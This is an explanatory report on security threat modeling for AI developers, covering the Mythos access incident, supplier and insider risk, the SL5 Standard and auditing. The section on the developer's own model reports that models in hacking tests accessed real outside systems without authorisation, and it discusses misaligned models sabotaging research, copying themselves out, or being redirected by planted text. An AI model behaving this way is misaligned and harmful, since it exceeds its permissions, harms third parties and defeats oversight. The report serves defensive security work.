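In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of the models that AISI tested. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), citing one unnamed person and documents Bloomberg had seen, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained unauthorized access on the day of the announcement. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and said it had found no breach beyond those systems. Anthropic has not confirmed the details that follow, which come from press accounts.

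One member of the group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model reportedly worked for a contractor and had some access to Anthropic's services. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, the group then guessed where the model was, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that works on AI training. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mercor breach back to LiteLLM, an open-source tool that one group of hackers had compromised and another used to get into Mercor.

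The chain ran through an open-source project, a supplier and a contractor before it reached Anthropic, and the people at its two ends may never have met. None of the accounts suggests that the group copied the weights. The example developer's tree would not cover this case, because its root is a copy of the weights outside the company. The developer needs another tree whose root is unauthorized use of the model, and that tree should count suppliers' staff as insiders.

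Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, as saying that thousands of people across about 40 companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. If 2,000 people each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of sharing their access, the chance that at least one would do so is 86 per cent, which supports his claim. He also says that China must already have the model, but this goes beyond the evidence, because a contractor's misuse of an account doesn't show that a state has obtained the model.

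The case also shows that a control can stop working even though nobody has changed it. Suppose the example developer hosts a model at an unlisted address that outsiders would guess 10 per cent of the time, and its login check wrongly admits 10 per cent of those who find it. An outsider would then get in 1 per cent of the time. If a supplier loses a file that reveals how the developer names its addresses, the figure rises to 10 per cent. A useful rule would be that within two days of any breach at a supplier, the developer changes everything the lost data could reveal. The developer should also check whether each control would still work if outsiders knew all about it.

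The group reportedly gave the model only simple tasks, such as building websites, to avoid notice. An alarm triggered by dangerous requests would have missed this activity, but a daily check of which accounts use the model, and from where, might have detected it.

Threat models should not overemphasize blended attacks, because some security lapses need no attacker. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on AI companies' internal models, lists two other lapses at Anthropic in March 2026 that needed none: a misconfigured publishing system that revealed Mythos early, and the accidental release of source code for one of its products.

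### The developer's own model as an insider

Developers increasingly use their own models to write code, run experiments and review logs, and a model with a network account has legitimate access, as an employee does. The *Threat Model* page of the SL5 Standard, a specification for RAND's highest security level, counts a model that is *misaligned* (pursuing aims its developer did not intend) or compromised as a distinct form of insider threat. Such a model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out. According to the page, defences against states already cover much of this threat, and its current revision adds no measures specific to misaligned models.

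Some controls work on both people and models. For example, a rule that limits who can read a file works the same way whichever makes the request. But models differ from people in three ways that matter for threat modeling. First, text that a model reads while working may be enough to redirect it, so an attacker doesn't need to bribe it. Second, one model may run as thousands of copies, which can act faster than staff can respond. Third, because the copies share the same weights, whatever misleads one will probably mislead the others.

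Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an error in the test environment had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), written after the company had found three of the four cases, attributes them to a failure of operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

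These incidents required both a supplier's mistake and a model that carried on, a combination nobody planned. They are weaker evidence about models in ordinary use, because Anthropic had switched off the safeguards for the tests. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, although it planned an independent review.

The company's search for further cases shows how hard it can be to find out what a model has done. A first scan of about 141,000 records missed one set of tests that had internet access. The company then scanned 481 million records and had its own model, Claude, review the 9.2 million that the first stage of this larger scan flagged. This found the four known incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four is only modest evidence that the scan works, because a method that misses half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. The four were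 also similar to one another, so a different kind of incident might be harder to find.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies list all the models they use internally, including those without safeguards and those that researchers have trained to misbehave. It also recommends assessing what each model can access and what would happen if it became an insider threat. It warns that companies using AI for this assessment should guard against models colluding.

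The example developer could begin by treating its model as a member of staff in each method. The asset list would include the model twice, as something to protect and as something that can read other assets. In the attack tree, the model can take the place of the recruited employee, with its own cost and probability. The design basis threat needs a new entry, since the IAEA's options for describing an insider, such as violent or non-violent, suit only people. The developer might then require that the model's account can open only the files its current task needs, and can't approve changes, alter alarms or administer the weight store. Staff can test this by instructing the model to open a dummy file that its task doesn't need and checking that the access system refuses the request.

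### Controls that share a person, supplier or team

In the kill-chain example, an intruder who stole one administrator account could silence five alarms. Reliability engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, meaning one event that defeats several safeguards at once.

Accidents happen at random, but an attacker who knows that one administrator runs two controls will try to recruit that administrator. If that attempt has a 0.5 chance of success, as in the combined path, the two controls would fail together about half the time. Controls that can fail from the same cause are therefore much weaker against a thief than their record against accidents suggests.

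Reviewing controls one at a time won't reveal the weaknesses they share. Suppose four controls protect the example developer's weights, and one dishonest employee can disable any control their team runs. If that team runs all four, the employee can disable them all.

| Control | Team that runs it | Supplier it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Login check at the weight store | Infrastructure | Supplier A |
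| List of permitted destinations | Infrastructure | Supplier B |
| Alarm on outgoing volume | Security | Supplier A |
| Second person approves each access | Research | None |

An attacker who recruits one infrastructure engineer disables two controls, as does one who compromises supplier A. An attacker who does both disables three, leaving only the second person's approval to get past. The developer's threat statement describes this kind of attacker, with one insider and influence over one supplier.

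The developer could require that at least two of the four controls keep working even if an attacker compromises any one employee and any one supplier. With three teams and two suppliers there are six combinations to check, and the two that pair supplier A with the infrastructure team or the research team fail. Replacing supplier A's alarm with software the developer writes itself fixes both. Moving the alarm to a new supplier C would not, since an attacker who compromised an infrastructure engineer and supplier C could again disable three controls. Software written in-house may be worse than the supplier's product, so the developer should confirm the new alarm works before relying on it.

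Requiring a second approval can fail in the same way. If 1 in 100 employees would approve a thief's request, two independent approvers would both do so once in 10,000 cases. If the approvers are two copies of the same model and the thief has found text that misleads it, the second approval adds almost no protection. The developer should have a person, or at least a different company's model, give one of the two approvals.

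A shared supplier can cause related failures within one company or across several. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same partner, so counting them as four independent failures would overstate the evidence about suppliers in general and understate the risk of using that partner again without changes. Mercor worked for several AI companies, and Tom's Hardware reports that Meta paused its contracts with Mercor after the breach. A developer that estimates its own risk separately from its rivals' would miss the chance that they all lose data in the same week.

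Sharing a secret with more suppliers makes a leak more likely, but spreading controls across more suppliers makes it less likely that they all fail together. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious breach in a year. If three suppliers all hold the same secret, such as how the developer names its systems, there is a 14 per cent chance that at least one of them loses it. If three controls each rely on a different supplier, the chance that breaches defeat all three in the same year is about 1 in 8,000, compared with 1 in 20 if they rely on the same one. The developer should therefore spread its controls across suppliers and give each secret to as few suppliers as possible.

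## Writing the requirement and checking that it is met

A requirement is useful only if someone who did not write the threat model can check it. The example developer's requirements have taken three forms. Some list controls, such as a physical security key for every login to the weight store. Others specify an attacker that the defence must beat in tests, as a design basis threat does. The rest set a bound, such as a cost of at least $1 million for the cheapest path to the weights, or at most a 2 per cent chance of theft a year.

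### Three forms and how each can fail

| Form | Methods that lead to it | Who can check it | How a developer can pass and still lose the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of controls | Asset lists, technique catalogues, feasibility scores | An auditor with a checklist | The attacker takes a route that the list's writers did not consider |
| Named attacker | Design basis threats | A red team that can imitate the attacker | The testers have less time, skill or freedom than the attacker |
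| Bound on cost or probability | Attack costs, probability models | An analyst who can repeat the calculation | The estimate improves while the defence stays the same |

An attack tree can lead to any of these forms of requirement. In the example developer's tree, a cut set gives a list of steps to block, a red team can attempt the exfiltration step, and the total gives a bound.

A bound on the chance of theft is the easiest requirement to meet without improving the defence. With four attempts a year and a 5 per cent success rate, the developer's annual chance of theft was 18.5 per cent, far above the board's limit of 2 per cent. If an analyst assumes only two serious attempts in five years, the estimate drops to 2 per cent. Nobody can prove the analyst wrong, because nobody has a record of attempts. The developer could fix the assumed number of attempts for a year at a time, so that only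 a better defence can lower the estimate during that year.

A developer can meet every item on a list of required controls and still be vulnerable to theft. For example, an auditor may correctly confirm that the weight store sends data only to permitted destinations, even though a thief could open an account with a storage company on the permitted list and send the weights there. A requirement that names the attacker the developer must stop avoids this problem, because a red team would look for such a route. But a red team's failure to steal the weights is only weak evidence that the developer could stop an attacker with far more people and time.

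Mitch and colleagues sort requirements differently in their RAND study of US security regimes, which range from nuclear power to payment cards. Their types include prescriptive and performance-based approaches, which the IAEA also distinguishes, and risk-informed standards, which are stricter where the danger is greater. Many of the regimes combine types, and none of the types in the study is a numerical bound. Under the rules for high-risk chemical plants, for example, the government set 18 outcomes, such as deterring theft, and reviewed each plant's plan for achieving them.

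The study's interviewees disagreed about prescriptive rules. One security manager found them easier to follow because they were unambiguous, while others found them too rigid, and one expert warned that companies treat a completed checklist as security. But a requirement that only states an outcome can be too vague to check. The study's example for AI would require developers to prevent sophisticated nation-state actors from accessing, copying or altering model weights. It doesn't specify how large an operation the developer must withstand, for how long, or what would count as proof. A threat statement would specify the size and length of the operation, and a test would specify what counts as proof.

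### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) combines a named attacker with a list of controls. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose contributors include security staff from leading AI developers. Version 0.1 is dated March 2026, and the task force updated it on 4 June.

Its adversary is an OC5 operation, the strongest of RAND's five classes. The drafters mainly have in mind a developer close to automating AI research, when a model is worth more used inside the company than sold to customers.

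Besides weights, the assets include research and software that would help an adversary build a comparable model, the inputs a model receives, which an attacker could poison, and its outputs, which a rival could use for distillation. The standard would therefore have covered the customer logs that the example developer left off its list. It aims to protect the secrecy, integrity and availability of all these assets. However, each company sets the capability threshold above which a model counts as a "covered model", so a company that set its threshold just above its best model would have no covered models to protect.

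*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a project to give developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, meaning they could activate it within three to six months of choosing to. Shielded buildings, chips with the right security features and a vetted workforce all take years to prepare, so the first version covers these and leaves most other controls for later. Chip makers, for instance, have to include security features before they finalise a design, so a developer that asks for them after the chips go on sale is too late. The institute thinks that, on the present path, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

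### What the overlay adds

The standard is an *overlay* on NIST's SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls. NIST leaves blanks in many of these controls, such as the list of commands that need two people's approval. An overlay fills in these blanks and adds guidance for a particular setting, so a company that already uses the catalogue can see what is new. Thiergart and colleagues wrote 43 controls in 10 of the catalogue's families.

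| Family | Controls | One thing the overlay asks for |
|---|---|---|
| System and communications protection | 11 | A physical cap on data leaving the machines that hold the weights |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | Protection against tampering while chips are being made |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Contracts that specify the security features of AI chips |
| System and information integrity | 5 | Chips that run only signed code |
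| Access control | 4 | A separate area where outside data waits for screening |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Double-door entrances |
| Personnel security | 3 | Repeat screening of staff every 13 to 18 months |
| Configuration management | 1 | Only approved software next to the weights |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | Chips that prove their identity before exchanging data |
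| Program management | 1 | Closer monitoring of staff with more access |

Some of the overlay's requirements are specific enough to check. It sets the screening interval at 18 months for staff with the least access and 13 months for those with the most. Elsewhere it doesn't fill in the values NIST left blank. For example, one control requires companies to run exfiltration tests but lets each one choose how often, so a developer that tested once a decade could still claim to comply.

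One control requires companies to screen all outside data for content designed to corrupt or manipulate a model, which nobody yet knows how to do well. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries, so they also ask companies to isolate incoming data and invest in research. A developer could install a detector, pass an audit and still let in poisoned data from an OC5 operation.

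An overlay also depends on the controls it is added to. A developer that adopted only these 43 controls would lack most of what the drafters consider necessary for SL5. The drafters plan to map the rest from Impact Level 6, a US Defense Department baseline.

### Two controls and the attacks behind them

A reader should be able to trace each control back to something an attacker would do. This is easy for the control on exfiltration, which addresses an attacker who can already read the weights and sends them out slowly enough to escape notice. To counter this, Thiergart and colleagues propose a hardware limit on outgoing data that works "even if attempts go undetected". They do not give a figure for the limit, and list it among their open questions.

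The example developer can work out its own cap. If an OC5 operation lasts two years, it can steal 1 terabyte by sending about 127 kilobits a second, so the cap has to be lower than that. If the thief can compress the file 16-fold, the cap has to be below 8 kilobits a second, or about 86 megabytes a day. The developer's customers exchange 4 gigabytes a day with the model. If half of that is answers, the answers alone would need more than 20 times the allowance, so the developer could not serve those customers from machines under such a cap.

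The drafters anticipated this difficulty and state that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Companies that don't meet this condition need other controls. The drafters also suggest shrinking the outputs first, for instance by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. A reader can tell when the control will fail because the text gives both the attack and the assumption.

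The control that requires an inventory of suppliers doesn't name an attack that the inventory is meant to address. Its one-sentence guidance only refers to another NIST publication, SP 800-161, so readers have to think of a reason themselves, such as the XZ Utils back door. NIST's text covers first-tier suppliers and the contracts they hold. The overlay widens this to "all suppliers" but doesn't specify whether an unpaid volunteer project is a supplier. If the control named the back door in XZ Utils, which was such a project, an auditor would know that these projects count.

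Ten of the 14 controls on acquisition and supply chains rely on the same NIST publication. The reasons for the controls on buildings and AI chips are more often clear. For example, the double doors stop someone from following an employee inside, and chips are protected during manufacture because an attacker who altered one then could bypass every other defence.

### Gaps in the standards an auditor can use

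Most developers will not build to SL5 soon, so auditors need standards for the levels below it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's review of widely used standards, applies them to single-owner data centres used only to train leading AI models. It concludes that the standards work in the settings they were written for but were not designed for AI training.

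Some of the gaps match problems at the example developer. The standards give too little protection to checkpoints (the developer had 240) and to the remote controllers in the management zone, which an intruder could use to spread across a whole cluster. Other gaps concern scale. Traffic between the machines in a training cluster is so heavy that the usual ways of inspecting it may not work, and pausing a run to investigate an alarm wastes expensive computing time. The review doesn't cover data centres that several companies share or those that run finished models for customers, and the gaps there may differ.

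Mitch and colleagues also found gaps by comparing the 126 measures that RAND recommends for SL2 to SL4 with five existing standards and guides. Several measures had no detailed standard, including the four independent security layers that RAND recommends at SL4 and the monitoring of how staff and software interact with the weights. Two auditors could therefore disagree about whether a developer has four layers, and neither could cite a text that settles the question.

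The foundation also recommends overlays that start from NIST's controls for high-impact systems. NIST is writing its own overlays for AI, but its *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assumes that the organisation already has the weaker set for moderate-impact systems in place. A claim that a developer "meets the overlay" therefore means little unless the reader knows which overlay and which baseline. NIST also invites organisations to use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like.

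Other standards are in progress. NIST's (2026) agenda for a workshop on 22 and 23 July lists a talk by Jair Aguirre of RAND on an SL3 standard. It also lists one by Bennett Tomlinson on a framework for an AI data centre security standard from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates AI models with their developers. The agenda gives only titles, so it shows that both projects existed in July but not what either would require. An SL3 standard may matter sooner than the SL5 one because, if the Financial Times was right that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or below level 3, SL3 is the next level they have to reach or prove they have reached.

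### How an auditor checks

An auditor has to find out whether a control exists, whether it works, and whether it still counters the attack it was meant to stop. The easiest way to answer the first two questions is to ask the company, but Mitch and colleagues describe two cases in which this went badly. US health regulators at first relied mainly on hospitals, insurers and others to assess their own protection of patients' records. When they began auditing a sample, they found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found missing login protections and poorly protected information. Many contractors now need an independent assessment.

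Independent checks can fail too. Researchers who tested the scanning tools used to certify companies in the payment card industry found that some tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. The US health regulator at one point had only 60 investigators for more than a million organisations. AI regulators would have an easier task because there are few leading developers.

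Mitch and colleagues had little public data on how secure the regulated companies were, so they could not tell which regime protects best. Their cases show that companies comply more when someone checks, but not that checks prevent thefts.

How much an auditor examines also matters. Suppose 12 of the 600 accounts that can read the example developer's training code have permissions they should not have. An auditor who examines 25 accounts at random will miss all 12 about 60 per cent of the time, and would need to examine about 130 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Software can compare all 600 with the approved list every night, so it is better to require that comparison and have the auditor test it by planting a wrong permission and seeing whether anyone notices.

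An audit visit can also miss a control that fails only some of the time. If the list of permitted destinations stops working for 30 days of the year, an auditor who visits on one random day has about an 8 per cent chance of seeing the failure. The developer should therefore record each control's state continuously and let the auditor read the record. Someone outside the team that runs the control should keep that record.

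Thiergart and colleagues ask for this kind of testing when a developer buys AI chips. Before accepting a delivery, the developer tests a sample to confirm that the host computer cannot read the chip's protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned code. The maker's assurance is not enough, because commercial threat models for such chips leave out physical attacks, which systems at SL5 must withstand.

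For buildings, the same standard lets a company's chief security officer or site security manager certify that the company has met the rules. The standard lists this as an open question, because a government would normally accredit such facilities. Experience with defence contractors is a reason to doubt self-certification, though private companies may have no government accreditor.

### Who may read a secret threat statement

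A government that wrote a threat statement for AI developers would probably keep the details secret, as the NRC does. A thief who read the full statement would learn which attacks the defence was not designed to stop. But the people who build and test the defence need to know enough of the details to do their work properly.

Mitch and colleagues describe two ways for a government to share secret intelligence with AI companies. It can give security clearances to selected employees, who learn the details but must read them in a secure room and can tell few of their colleagues. Or it can write *tearlines*, declassified summaries that describe a threat without revealing the source. More people can read a tearline, but it contains less information. One person from industry complained that the government shares too much technical data that companies can obtain themselves, and too few of the broad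 assessments that executives need. An estimate of an attacker's likely size and patience is one of these broad assessments.

The form of the requirement affects how many people need clearance. If the government or a few cleared employees turn the statement into a list of controls, engineers and auditors can work from the list alone, but a red team imitating the attacker still needs the statement itself. An uncleared auditor can confirm that the listed controls are in place but cannot judge whether they are strong enough, so someone with clearance has to review the list whenever the statement changes.

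Requirements can also reveal the secret information they are based on. Someone who knows that the example developer's weights take up 1 terabyte, and that the developer caps outgoing data at 127 kilobits a second, can work out that the developer expects a thief to keep going for about two years. The developer should restrict access to the figures in its requirements as well as to the statement, and should restrict audit reports even more tightly, since they list the failed checks.

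The SL5 Standard avoids most of this difficulty because it takes its adversary from RAND's published classes, so anyone can debate whether the assumed attacker is strong enough. But its description of the attacker omits whatever intelligence agencies know about the states that might attack.

### What should reopen a requirement

Without a deadline, security guidance can go unreviewed for years. An independent review found that the Department of Homeland Security had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and some plants thought the guidance no longer applied to them. A fixed review interval, such as the IAEA's 12 to 18 months, would prevent that, but an assumption can become false between reviews. The developer should therefore record what each requirement assumes and revisit the requirement when an assumption stops being true.

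The 10-megabit-per-second cap on the weight store's outgoing traffic works together with the 50-gigabyte alarm and a six-hour response. At that speed, the alarm goes off after 11 hours. If a thief has compressed the weights tenfold, the transfer takes 22 hours, which leaves staff 11 hours to cut the link. With 16-fold compression, the transfer takes less than 14 hours and staff have under three. The requirement stops working once anyone can compress the weights more than about 13-fold, though an auditor would still find the cap in place and the alarm going off on time. Researchers have already estimated that 16-fold compression is possible, so the developer should reopen this requirement now. Lowering the alarm threshold to 20 gigabytes would make the requirement work up to about 21-fold compression, provided that ordinary traffic stays below the new threshold.

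The developer can keep these records in a table, which also shows an auditor the attack behind each control.

| Requirement | Attacker's action | What it assumes | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-megabit cap, with alarm and six-hour response | Sending the file out at full speed | Nobody can shrink the file more than 13-fold | Better compression, or a smaller model |
| At most 20 people can open the training method | Getting one of them to leak it | Rivals have not found an equivalent | A rival publishes one, or the method leaks |
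| A named reviewer approves suppliers' software | Tampering with an update | The developer knows every program that can reach the store | New software, or a breach at a supplier |
| The model's account opens only files its task needs | Redirecting the model with planted text | The access system enforces the limit, whatever the model does | A new model, or a new kind of task |

Thiergart and colleagues build some triggers for repeating checks into the SL5 Standard. Under the standard, a company reviews each job's sensitivity every year and whenever its duties change significantly, and screens employees again when they move to a more sensitive job. It also records which version of a detector screened each piece of outside data, so that it can screen old data again when detectors improve. The example developer could likewise record which version of the threat model each requirement came from,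 and check those from older versions first when the model changes.

Developers should also revisit their requirements after incidents at other companies, but they can do so only if they receive usable reports. In the strictest regime that Mitch and colleagues outline, developers would report significant security incidents to a regulator within 72 hours. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the industry has no common vocabulary for events such as weight theft or checkpoint tampering. Without one, two companies could describe the same attack so differently that a third would not recognise it as a reason to act.

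Some requirements take longer to change than others. The developer can lower a cap or an alarm threshold in a day, so it can set both for the attackers it faces now and tighten them later. A shielded building or a new chip takes years, and attackers will have better tools by the time it is ready. The developer therefore has to write those requirements for the attackers it expects several years from now, with less evidence about their abilities.
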